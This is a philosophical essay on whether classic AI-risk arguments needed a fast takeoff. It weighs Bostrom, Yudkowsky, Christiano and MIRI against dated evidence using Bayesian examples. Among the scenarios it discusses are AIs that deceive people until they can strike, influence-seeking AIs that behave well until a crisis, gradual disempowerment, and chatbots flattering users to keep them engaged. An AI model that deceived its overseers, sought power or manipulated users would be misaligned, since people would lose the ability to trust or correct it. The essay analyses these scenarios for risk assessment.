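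For the turn to come as a surprise anyway, the first AIs that want to deceive people must already be good at it. That would be a discontinuity in one ability, which is possible even when overall progress is smooth. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how something similar could happen in an AI with a specialised part and a general reasoning part. The general part improves unnoticed because the specialised part still gives better answers. Once the general part overtakes it, the whole system suddenly starts to improve quickly. Bostrom used this to argue about takeoff speed, not deception, so a proponent who applied it to deception would be adding a premise that needs its own argument.

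Adamczewski was therefore right that the argument for a likely catastrophe needed a premise about the pace of progress, but too strict in saying that it needed a discontinuous jump. A takeoff of a year or two with a clear leader would have been enough. If the takeoff had lasted decades, Bostrom could still have argued that a catastrophe was possible, but little he wrote would have supported calling it likely.

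### What Christiano and Grace put in its place

In the gradual version that Adamczewski credits to Christiano and Grace, people have to solve alignment before they deploy advanced AIs throughout the economy. Bostrom's leading project must be far ahead of the next most capable one to win, but in the gradual version AIs as a group need only be far ahead of people, and no single AI has to dominate the others.

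Christiano gave the fullest version in a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, which describes two ways for this to happen. In one, people train AIs to improve whatever they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, when they actually want less crime. As AIs take over more of running companies and governments, the measures improve, but people understand less of what is happening and lose the ability to change course. In the other, training happens to produce AIs that seek influence, and these behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a shock such as a war or a large cyberattack makes many of them fail at once, and people cannot recover.

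Both versions are repairs in Lakatos's sense because each replaces the old premise with a new one. Whether the new premises support the conclusion as well as the old one did depends on what the conclusion is meant to be.

Adamczewski thought that Christiano and Grace were agnostic about whether the harm would be severe enough to count as an existential risk. Permanent loss of human control over the future could be as bad as extinction by some standards, but a reader would have to accept those standards. Other researchers have since applied the label to gradual scenarios. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), co-written by the computer scientist David Duvenaud, refers in its subtitle to existential risks from incremental AI development.

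The newer catastrophe builds up slowly, though it can still end suddenly, as in Christiano's second version. This weakens the explanation of why nobody prevents it, because Bostrom could say that people would have no time, while Christiano and Grace have to assume that people would have time and fail to use it. A defender can reply that a fault may be obvious and still be hard to fix, and that a slightly misaligned AI may be too profitable to switch off. That seems plausible, especially given the slow response to climate change, but it is a premise about institutions and needs evidence about them.

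The conclusion of the newer arguments is also harder to assign a probability to. Adamczewski noted that people had generally made them in less detail than the older ones. In 2020 Garfinkel said that much of the newer case came down to a couple of blog posts from the past year, and that he would not be comfortable urging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers on that basis alone. He found these arguments more sympathetic than the classic ones, and he still wanted the field to grow. But in 2020, someone who had come to think catastrophe likely after reading *Superintelligence* could not simply apply that estimate to the newer arguments, which were much less developed.

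### Objections to the test

Critics can easily mistake a prominent premise for a necessary one. Bostrom spends about 29 pages on the speed of takeoff and on who would come out ahead. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* fairly describes rapid takeoff as his major argument for a decisive strategic advantage, but the example of the one-year takeoff shows that it isn't his only one. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the takeoff chapter, thought the case for faster takeoffs was weak, but a conclusion can still depend on a weakly supported premise.

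A premise can be necessary even if nobody mentions it, so counting the pages devoted to each premise can miss it. Currie recounts that Cauchy claimed the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is always continuous. One simple exception is the sequence $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$, whose functions are all continuous between 0 and 1 but converge to a function that is 0 everywhere except at $x = 1$, where it is 1. Philipp Seidel later examined Cauchy's proof and found that it needed a condition Cauchy had not stated, now called uniform convergence.

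An author may also have several arguments for the same conclusion, each sufficient without the others. The judge should then run the test on the whole book. Bostrom has a chapter on worlds in which no single power takes over, and it covers wages, population growth and the question whether one power might still emerge later. So his book did not fall silent about slow takeoffs. But a conclusion can keep some support and lose most of it. If one argument makes catastrophe 40 per cent likely, and an independent one makes it 10 per cent likely, together they give

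$$1 - (0.6 \times 0.9) = 0.46.$$

Without the first argument, the figure is 10 per cent. The author could truthfully say that catastrophe remains possible without the lost premise, but this would mislead anyone who took it to mean that little had changed.

Like an obscure disclaimer, an argument that the author held at the time but never published helps answer a charge of bad faith but doesn't support the published argument.

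Finally, a premise may have been a worst-case assumption for planning. An engineer can design a bridge for the worst storm in a century without expecting that storm. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff humanity's fate would depend on preparations already in place, while in a slow one better solutions would gradually make most early preparations obsolete. Someone deciding what to work on in 2014 could therefore concentrate on fast takeoff even if they thought it improbable.

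This defence supports the conclusion that people should prepare, which requires only that a fast takeoff be possible, but not the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. It also doesn't fit everything Bostrom wrote, since he said that a takeoff, if one occurs, "will likely be explosive". A proponent who relies on it should be able to cite a passage from the time that presents fast takeoff as a case to plan for, not as a forecast.

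## How much a late declaration should lower confidence

An argument that works without fast takeoff works equally well whether its author first noticed this in 2008 or in 2025. The date can still affect how much someone should believe, because a proponent who names the core after the evidence has arrived can leave out whatever the evidence has damaged, which guarantees that the core survives.

### Five premises and a core of three

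Suppose a programme has five premises. If the programme is sound, each premise has a 0.9 chance of holding up against the evidence. If it is unsound, each has a 0.6 chance. Proponents name three of the premises as the core beforehand, and all three hold up. The chance of that result is

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73 \text{ if sound}, \qquad 0.6^3 \approx 0.22 \text{ if unsound}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. The result should multiply a judge's odds by that factor, so a judge who started at even odds should now be about 77 per cent confident that the programme is sound.

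Now suppose the proponents wait for the evidence and then name any three premises that held up. They can do this whenever at least three of the five survive, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{5-k} \approx 0.99 \text{ if sound}, \qquad \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68 \text{ if unsound}.$$

The likelihood ratio is now about 1.5, which raises a judge's confidence from 50 to 59 per cent. Proponents of an unsound programme could produce a surviving core about two times in three, so producing one is weak evidence that the programme is sound.

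These figures rest on some generous assumptions, above all that any three premises would suffice for the conclusion. Real arguments are rarely so flexible. If the conclusion needs the first two premises plus either the third or the fourth, the chance that a workable core survives is 0.80 for a sound programme and 0.30 for an unsound one, a ratio of about 2.7. So a late declaration should lower confidence less when the argument has fewer ways to survive, and a judge can use the deletion test to count those ways. The example also assumes that the premises fail independently once we know whether the programme is sound. If all five survived or failed together, the ratio would be 1.5 whether the core was named early or late.

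The judge in this example also knows very little, only that the proponents have three surviving premises. In practice people usually know about the failures too. Each survivor multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, and each failure multiplies them by $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. Three survivors and two failures therefore give

$$1.5^3 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.21,$$

which takes a judge from even odds down to 17 per cent. The date of the declaration doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. The two failures do all the damage.

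An early declaration can be a reason to ignore those failures. Proponents who said beforehand that two premises were optional were in effect claiming that those premises were about as likely to fail in a sound programme as in an unsound one. If they were right, the failures are not evidence either way, and the ratio goes back up to 3.4. Proponents who call the premises optional afterwards are making the same claim, but they already know which premises they need to excuse, so their declaration is weak evidence that the claim is true. Whether the judge should end up nearer 17 or 77 per cent depends on whether the claim is true.

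Critics can also name the core late. Even in a sound programme, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five premises fails, so a critic who waits for a failure and then calls that premise the core will "refute" a sound programme that often. The critic therefore also needs evidence from before the anomaly that the premise was central.

### What earlier numbers would reveal

Authors who published probabilities, as advance registration would require, make all this much easier. Imagine two authors, Ruth and Tom, who both put the chance of some premise at 0.8 and the chance of the conclusion, if the premise is true, at 0.9. They disagree about what happens without it. Ruth gives the conclusion a chance of 0.3 in that case and Tom gives it 0.85. Their overall confidence is

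$$\text{Ruth: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78, \qquad \text{Tom: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.85 = 0.89.$$

When the premise fails, Ruth's confidence should fall from 0.78 to 0.3, and Tom's only from 0.89 to 0.85. Both might then write that the premise was never essential, but only Tom would be right.

Evidence rarely refutes a premise outright. If it only halves the premise's probability, from 0.8 to 0.4, Ruth's confidence should fall to 0.54 and Tom's to 0.87. Ruth should therefore lower her confidence before the premise is conclusively refuted, but her critics can't yet demand that she lower it to 0.3.

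A judge doesn't need to find the crucial number in print, because three others determine it. If $K$ is the conclusion and $P$ the premise,

$$P(K \mid \neg P) = \frac{P(K) - P(P)\,P(K \mid P)}{1 - P(P)}.$$

This calculation is sensitive to rounding. With the premise at 0.8, an error of 0.01 in the overall figure changes the answer by 0.05. But the overall figure and the probability of the premise can be enough on their own. Somebody who was 95 per cent sure of the conclusion and 80 per cent sure of the premise must, to be consistent, have given the conclusion at least a 75 per cent chance without the premise. Even a premise that guaranteed the conclusion would account for only 80 of the 95 points. Very confident authors may therefore have committed themselves early to a premise being inessential without saying so. The figures show only what they believed, and they may have had no good argument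 for it.

A declaration made without numbers is testimony, and its weight depends on how likely the author would have been to make it if it were false. Suppose a judge shares Ruth and Tom's figures and is assessing a third author, who is equally likely to resemble either of them. Before the anomaly, someone like Tom might well have mentioned that the premise was optional (say a 50 per cent chance), while someone like Ruth had little reason to (5 per cent). After the anomaly, almost everyone like Tom would say it (95 per cent), but so would many people like Ruth (60 per cent), perhaps without noticing that their view had changed. These percentages are invented, but their order seems right.

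| What the judge learns, besides the premise's failure | Ratio in favour of "inessential" | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.58 |
| A late declaration | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| An early declaration | 10 | 0.80 |

The judge's confidence in the conclusion was about 0.84 before the premise failed. The failure lowers it a lot, and the late declaration then raises it a little, so the declaration itself is not evidence against the conclusion. If the documents show that the declaration is false, the judge should also trust the author's other unsupported claims less.

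### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long argued about a closely related view, predictivism, which holds that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. In the simplest sense, a theory *predicts* evidence if someone proposed the theory before the evidence was known, and *accommodates* evidence if someone constructed the theory to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Stuart Mill thought in 1843 that successful predictions would impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later explained that they seem impressive because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. That reason deserves the credit, so a lucky guess gets no extra support from having been made before the data were known.

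Lakatos gave the Copernicans more credit than Tycho's followers for the phases of Venus because the Copernicans had predicted them in advance. John Worrall rejects this in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), arguing that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first and that the real problem is ad hoc theorising. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, but they still counted it as strong evidence for his theory because he hadn't used it to build the theory. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel.

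Worrall's best example of the opposite is creationism. The Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse suggested that God had created the world with the fossils already in the rocks. This version of creationism fits the fossil record perfectly. Anyone who already believes that God made the world in 4004 BC has excellent reason to adopt it, but the fossils give nobody else any reason to become a creationist. Worrall calls this conditional support, meaning that the evidence favours one version of a general theory over others, assuming the general theory is true.

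Physicists legitimately do the same thing. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so a physicist calculates it from the fringes in a two-slit experiment. The fringes support the claim about the wavelength but give no new reason to believe in waves. Unlike the creationist, the physicist can then use that wavelength to predict the result of a one-slit experiment, and a success there does support the general theory. Worrall also holds that evidence fully supports a theory when it follows naturally from the theory's central idea. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and this follows from Copernicus's idea that the Earth moves, because we would see Mars drift backwards whenever we overtook it.

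On this account, proponents of the AI risk case who base their assumed takeoff speed on recent progress get at most conditional support from that progress. If progress is gradual, people who already expect an AI catastrophe have good reason to expect a slower one, but no one else gains a reason to expect a catastrophe.

Alan Musgrave, whose earlier paper Worrall was answering, had objected that this makes confirmation depend on biography. If two scientists reached the same theory, one using the data and one not, the same evidence would support the theory for only one of them. Worrall eventually answered that it matters whether anyone *needed* the data to reach the theory. The deletion test is therefore more important than the date of a late declaration, because nobody needed recent evidence to reach the slow version if the older premises already supported the conclusion.

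Roger White gave a different argument in 2003, comparing a theorist to an archer. When a theorist has picked a theory that fits the data, the explanation is either that the theorist designed it to fit or that the theorist has a reliable way of aiming at the truth. If we know the theorist designed it to fit, the fit is no evidence about the theorist's aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White thought that predicting data would keep its advantage over designing a theory to fit it even for readers who knew all the theorist's evidence, because nobody can see exactly how reliable the theorist's methods of judgement are.

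People who correctly said in advance which premises mattered have shown that they understand their own argument. People who say it afterwards may understand it just as well, but they haven't shown it. This seems to be the best philosophical reason to care about when a declaration was made.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, think accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already seen, is dangerous only when it leads to overfitting, where a theory is so flexible that it matches the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. In their example, Penny proposes a theory after seeing some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If we can inspect both theories and measure how well each balances fit against simplicity, it makes no difference who predicted what. Hirotugu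 Akaike's measure, for example, takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. If we can't see the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

Nobody can calculate Akaike's score for an argument about superintelligence, so the judge is more like someone who can't see Penny's and Annie's theories. But the comparison is loose because, as Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field*, Hitchcock and Sober's examples are about getting from measurements to a pattern, such as working out the width of a desk, and not about theories in any strong sense. The AI risk case has too few measurements to overfit, and its proponents are more likely to make it so flexible that it fits everything.

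In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers. Most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred theories that had successfully predicted new phenomena, but the social scientists did not. Most scientists and most philosophers thought ad hoc hypotheses were less than ideal, but only a minority rejected them outright. Critics who dismiss a hypothesis simply because it is ad hoc are therefore stricter than most of the scientists surveyed.

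### Hypothesising after the results are known

*HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) named the common habit of hypothesising after the results are known, which means presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it all along. The harm is clearest when researchers run many tests. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false positive. Publishing only that hypothesis makes the risk of error look like 5 per cent.

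A late declaration isn't quite the same as HARKing, because Kerr was mainly concerned with researchers who add a hypothesis that fits the results, while a proponent who calls fast takeoff inessential is removing a premise that doesn't fit the evidence. *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, by the psychologist Mark Rubin, covers removal too. Rubin thinks it is never acceptable to construct a hypothesis from the results without disclosing it, but always acceptable to take one from the published literature after seeing the results. He thinks researchers may leave out an earlier hypothesis that the results didn't support only if it was poorly tested and unrelated to the study's conclusions.

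Rubin's rule for suppression applies well to the AI dispute. A proponent who says that a premise was never essential is claiming that it was unrelated to the conclusion. That may be true, but the critic disputes it, so it can't also justify leaving the premise out. The proponent is in a better position than the researcher in one important respect, because the old arguments about takeoff are public and anyone can compare them with the new ones, whereas a researcher's discarded hypothesis may exist only in a notebook.

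Mohseni argues in *HARKing*, a later paper with the same main title as Kerr's, that choosing hypotheses after seeing the data can make published findings more or less reliable, depending on whether those hypotheses are more or less likely to be true to begin with than ones chosen beforehand. For example, suppose a test gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time and detects 80 per cent of real effects. If half of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, about 6 per cent of their positive results will be false. If only a tenth are true, about 36 per cent will be false.

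This is probably the strongest argument for a late core. People who choose a core in 2025 know much more about AI than people did in 2008, so they may choose better. Mohseni doesn't defend hiding the change, though, and this argument doesn't justify hiding it either.

### Is this a genetic fallacy?

Defenders might say that lowering confidence because a declaration came late is a clear case of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin made a similar complaint about use-novelty, saying that a theorist's hopes and intentions don't seem to have the right kind of connection to the theory's credibility. Many philosophers separate how people discover an idea from how they justify it, and think only the justification should count.

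The objection is correct against a critic who concludes that AI is safe because proponents changed their story, since an author's behaviour in 2025 can't make a superintelligence easier to control. It is also correct against anyone who has checked the argument without the disputed premise, found it convincing, and then lowers their confidence because the declaration came late.

Most readers who believe that misaligned AIs would seek power, or that attempts to correct them would fail, believe it partly because thoughtful people who have spent years on the question do. The philosopher Eric Barnes uses the term "epistemic pluralist" for someone who treats other people's published probabilities as evidence. Such a person relies on experts' judgement, so it is reasonable to look at their record and ask how the experts arrived at those probabilities, and whether they would have said the same thing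 whatever had happened.

Douglas and Magnus tell a story about a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit, and then publicly "predicts" the result she already has. Most people feel that her lie is serious, but it would be minor if the date of a prediction had no bearing on how much we should believe the theory. Douglas and Magnus argue that prediction is valuable because our knowledge is incomplete. A reader who could see every premise and exactly how well it was supported might not need to know the dates, but nobody reads scientific theories that way, let alone arguments about machines that don't exist yet.

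How much a late declaration should lower confidence depends on how much the reader relies on the proponents' judgement. Someone who takes the whole case on trust should give the timing a lot of weight, because that judgement is all they have to go on. Someone who works through the argument and assigns their own probabilities should let the timing affect only the steps where they still rely on the proponents.

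## Whether fast takeoff was ever essential, by the dated record

Yudkowsky undisputedly expected a fast takeoff, but people disagree about whether his argument needed one. The answer depends on which conclusion the argument is meant to support. Proponents have argued both that misaligned AI is a serious problem and that building a superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, and the first takes much less to show. The answer may also differ for the three claims that "fast takeoff" combines, which are about speed, a discontinuity and a single leading project.

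### What Yudkowsky defended in 2008 and 2011

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote a long series of blog posts about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly, a process nicknamed "foom". The book that collects their posts also contains the transcript of their live debate in 2011.

Ben Garfinkel used this book in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He quotes Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team of programmers finds some deep insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. Garfinkel dates the quotation to the 2008 debate, but it is on page 436, in the transcript of the 2011 debate, which starts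 on page 431. Yudkowsky was therefore still describing the scenario three years later, which if anything helps Garfinkel's argument.

The scenario contains all three claims: one tiny team succeeds alone, AI has little effect on the world until then, and the rest happens quickly. Earlier in the book, when Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.

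Yudkowsky's reasons were fairly general. A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, and the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with an operating system. A small change in architecture seemed to explain why people do science and chimpanzees don't. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning accumulated knowledge and data. Neither man foresaw today's systems, but Garfinkel seems right that Hanson's view fits them better, since developers train them with enormous amounts of both.

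This establishes that Yudkowsky held all three claims by 2011, but it provides little evidence about whether his case for AI risk depended on them. Two people arguing about whether a premise is true have no particular reason to discuss what would follow if it were false.

### Disclaimers from before the anomaly

Some of Yudkowsky's readers did discuss whether fast takeoff was essential. In an online thread from the early 2010s, in which people still call MIRI the Singularity Institute, a commenter complained that people regularly say a hard takeoff must be probable, or at least possible, to justify research on friendly AI. The commenter didn't think this was particularly relevant. When the post's author remarked that even a slow-takeoff AI would eventually "explode", the commenter replied that it didn't have to, because "gradual growth into a global power" strong enough to threaten humans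 would suffice. The author agreed that the institute's research was the most important kind whether takeoff was fast or slow.

The commenter also described a catastrophe without conflict. If people made computer copies of human minds, the copies' values might slowly drift until the future no longer contained what people care about now. This is close to the gradual loss of control that Christiano wrote about in 2019.

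The idea that the AI risk case could do without fast takeoff is older than the evidence against fast takeoff. But the thread also helps critics, because the commenter complained that people often said the opposite and wanted somebody to write up the argument so there would be something to cite. If a sympathetic reader thought in about 2012 that nobody had written it up properly, later readers can hardly be blamed for missing it.

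Yudkowsky himself came closer to a disclaimer in the list he gave Caplan in March 2016. In the third item, he wrote that "under scenarios seeming more plausible than not" it is possible that AIs will improve very fast, end up with a very large lead in ability, or both to some degree. Because either is enough, an AI that took thirty years to become far more capable than people would satisfy this premise. In the fourth item, he concludes from the first three that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The argument as he wrote it there didn't need speed, a jump or a single leading project.

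He still expected a fast takeoff. In a comment under Caplan's reply, he said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed a Turing test covering every human ability that a one-hour conversation can examine, and life as we know it was still going on two years later. He added that he would be pretty shocked if AI got that far at all before the end of the world. A defender would hope to find an author like this, who publicly expects a fast takeoff but states his argument so that it doesn't depend on one.

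However, the list is weaker than it looks. Caplan objected that a "possibility" exists in every scenario and asked for a probability with a date, and Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter. A premise about what is possible can show that a problem deserves work, but not that disaster is likely. The list shows that Yudkowsky didn't invent the modest version of his case after contrary evidence appeared, but it doesn't support the much stronger conclusion of his 2025 book.

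In another statement, from 2017, Yudkowsky stopped relying on self-improvement to argue for fast takeoff, but he still expected takeoff to be fast. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, had just taught itself to play Go far better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly argued from self-improvement in his debate with Hanson, but that the history of computer Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He thought at the time that the evidence had turned out more extreme than his own position, so he was not revising his argument to save it from contrary evidence.

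### The 2018 case for continuity and the 2021 reply

In February 2018 Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds*, and AI Impacts published a similar case. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He defined "slow takeoff" in measurable terms, as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

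The definition allows for more speed than its name suggests. Measure each year's growth in doublings, so that growth of 3 per cent is about 0.043 of a doubling, and suppose that it rises by a factor $k$ every year. The four years before the first one-year doubling then contain

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k^2} + \frac{1}{k^3} + \frac{1}{k^4}$$

doublings. This comes to at least 1 as long as $k$ is no more than about 1.9. At that rate, the world would go from 3 per cent growth to doubling its output in a year in only about five years, and Christiano would still call the takeoff slow. What he disputed was mainly whether people would see a smaller transformation before the big one, so it is possible to agree with him about continuity and still expect the whole thing to be over within a decade.

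Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", and he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of world output would come first. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AIs from affecting the economy much, so output would stay on trend until an AI could bypass them.

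Yudkowsky did not deny that AI would have precursors. He noted that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. He argued that an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions will wait, while one that can hide everything will strike, so a small gain in ability could produce a huge change in what happens. His favourite evidence was again the chimpanzee, which has at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but nothing like 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. Christiano had already replied in the essay that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas people who build AI are trying to make it useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because knowing that the circumstances differ isn't enough to work out the shape of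 the new curve.

In this reply Yudkowsky moved the discontinuity from an AI's abilities to their consequences. A four-year doubling of world output with everyone still alive would contradict that position. World output has not yet doubled in either four years or one, so the question remains open under Christiano's definition. Yudkowsky also warned readers against treating his story about an AI that secretly improves itself as the "lynchpin" of his worldview. He gave no such warning about abruptness, which he expected as strongly as ever.

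The contrary evidence therefore arrived at different times for different claims. The expectation that a small team with modest computers would build the first general AI was in trouble by the mid-2010s, when neural networks trained on large amounts of data and computing power took over the field. The evidence against a short crossing of the human range came later, because it requires AIs that have spent years within that range, and few people before about 2020 would have said that any had. A declaration from 2022 is late for the small-team claim but only a little late, if at all, for the claim about speed.

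### The declarations of 2022

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, which LessWrong's *Recursive self-improvement* dates to 12 June 2022, MIRI's Soares and Bensinger answered people who had asked why MIRI had spent so long on the subject. They say MIRI was responding to the mistakes of the time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought computing would keep its familiar pace even after AIs joined the research, and Hanson thought a superintelligence couldn't outstrip the rest of humanity. Recursive self-improvement offered a simple argument that AI would far surpass people, and Soares thinks the argument is still correct. The change over the decade, he says, was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI that could kill everyone before it could improve itself much.

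This explains much of the emphasis, but it is too generous as history. A later commenter pointed out that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a self-improving "seed AI", and that in 2011 Yudkowsky had jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". People are unlikely to plan to build something they mention only for the sake of argument. Soares and Bensinger partly concede this. They say that a seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, and that MIRI deserves criticism for being slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares joined the field only in 2013 or 2014, so he is a better witness for the later years than for 2008.

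They call self-improvement optional, but they still conclude that a sufficiently smart AI will "rapidly" leave people behind. In the comments, Christiano said that this still seemed to rest on a strong assumption that the boring version of the future, in which AI speeds up research step by step, wouldn't happen. Soares replied that self-improvement wasn't the crux for him. He expected another shock like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had previously conflated this threshold with the threshold for self-improvement, and he apologised for that. So in 2022 Soares changed his reason for expecting an abrupt takeoff but still expected one.

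A more direct denial came about a week later, in the comments under Garfinkel's post. Garfinkel had written that fast takeoff was arguably the central premise of the classic arguments, because presentations often began with it and built the rest on it. A defender of Yudkowsky, apparently Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, replied that he couldn't remember any writing that said fast takeoff was necessary. He doubted that it mattered much whether AI took a week or four years to vastly exceed human intelligence. He thought that more than twenty years might change things, but that almost nobody expected it to take that long.

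In reply, Garfinkel cited Caplan's copy of the 2016 list and the passage in *Superintelligence* that derives human extinction from three points, including a decisive strategic advantage. He admitted that the list's wording about speed was ambiguous. He also listed four of the best-developed pieces by MIRI and its associates, all with "Intelligence Explosion" in the title. Habryka then said that takeoff speeds between one week and ten years *are* a core premise of the classic arguments, and that the situation would look very different if AI spent five or more years in the human range.

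I think critics would plainly be unfair to say the ten-year figure stretches "fast" to cover whatever happens, since it comes from someone who had named four years as harmless and twenty as a possible problem before Garfinkel produced any evidence. The claim also rules something out, and the five-year remark gives it a deadline, although nobody said when the five years begin. If AIs entered the human range with GPT-3 in 2020, the five years have already passed. If they entered it with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the five years finish at the end of 2027. If they enter it only when one system can do everything a typical professional can, the five years may not have begun. Someone who keeps choosing a later start as each deadline approaches would be redefining terms to avoid counterexamples, as Delta did with polyhedra.

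### What MIRI and its defenders said in 2025

MIRI's *The Problem*, posted on its website in February 2025, still argues that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. As evidence, it cites Go, where programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. It also says that people will need to solve many alignment problems on the first critical try, "with little time to iterate". The claim that there will be little time has no support without a short takeoff.

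Much of the rest of the argument holds without fast takeoff. One claim is that people can't learn how an AI will behave when it has a real chance to take over by watching it when it has none, just as nobody learns whether a candidate would abuse power by giving them power in a board game. This claim doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Another is that superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage over humans, which doesn't require any one project to have such an advantage over its rivals.

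But even here, takeoff speed seems to affect the risk. MIRI wants governments to stop superintelligence development for a long time, and says solving alignment could take several generations of researchers. If more time would help that much, a takeoff lasting several decades should be less dangerous than one lasting a year, unless people learned almost nothing from the systems they had in the meantime.

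MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Anyone who accepts a 90 per cent chance on that condition, and gives a fast takeoff an 80 per cent chance, must give extinction at least a 50 per cent chance without a fast takeoff, since $(0.9 - 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5$. So a belief that speed is inessential may well have been sincere. But there is no argument for extinction after a slow takeoff as detailed as the one for a fast takeoff.

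The plainest statement that fast takeoff isn't essential came in the exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms wrote that catastrophe would still be the most likely outcome if AI progressed relatively slowly. He went through a summary of the book's argument and concluded that its first four points, which run from the possibility of superintelligence to the usefulness of power, don't depend on takeoff speed. That seems correct. The fifth point, that people get only one chance, is harder to separate from takeoff speed. Harms agreed that a long, slow period of exposure to weaker AIs would help people prepare, but denied that it would give them a second chance with a system that could take over.

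Collier noticed that speed also used to support another step in the argument. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected that engineers would design an AI's values, which would then change suddenly as the AI improved itself. The 2025 book instead relies mainly on the fact that developers now grow AIs by training and can't simply write ethics into them. This new premise does more to explain why today's systems might have the wrong goals. Collier answers that when current AIs misbehave, their motives aren't very alien. Chatbots flatter people to keep them using the product, and developers have largely dealt with the open hostility of early systems. She accepts that this is evidence about weak AIs, but the book can't use weak AIs as evidence for strange goals and then dismiss them when they look ordinary.

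Harms quoted her as calling an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows", but her published review instead calls fast takeoff a "key plank of previous iterations" of the story and central to the belief that extinction is nearly inevitable. The later wording is easier to defend, because Soares had already said in 2022 that an AI might kill everyone before it could improve itself much.

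### Whether the anomaly still stands in late 2026

All these declarations assume that the evidence has gone against fast takeoff. That was a reasonable summary in 2022 but is less clear now. *The Problem* pointed out in 2025 that people were already using AI to speed up software development, including AI research, and predicted that AIs would do more and more of this work themselves.

Help with research doesn't by itself amount to an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI does a share $s$ of the research instantly and at no cost, and that people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of at most

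$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

When AI does a quarter of the work ($s = 0.25$), the limit on the speedup is about 1.33. The limit is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90 per cent and 100 when it does 99 per cent. Because most of the acceleration comes near the end, progress would look fairly ordinary for a long time and could then surge, even if AI's share of the work rises smoothly.

A sudden rise in that share wouldn't be good evidence of a discontinuity in capability either. If many tasks are about equally hard, a steadily improving AI can become good enough to take over a lot of them within a few months.

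The use of AI in AI research fits poorly with one of the 2022 declarations. Soares guessed that self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period, because a messy neural network would be hard for an AI to improve. He hedged this and expected some self-modification. But AIs already help with the research that produces their successors, and nobody has lost control of the world. In that respect, events look more like the boring automation that Christiano described in the comments. Yudkowsky can say that he predicted decades ago that AIs would work on AI, but this does little to favor his view over those of Christiano and Hanson, who expected it too.

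The anomaly still counts against the basement scenario, because the first highly capable systems needed huge amounts of computing power and data, and no later surge in automated research can change that. It was always premature to treat the evidence as refuting a short takeoff, because the period in question is only now beginning. If AI comes to do nearly all of the research and progress then continues at about its present rate for several more years, that will be strong evidence against a short takeoff.

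### Speed, discontinuity and a single leader

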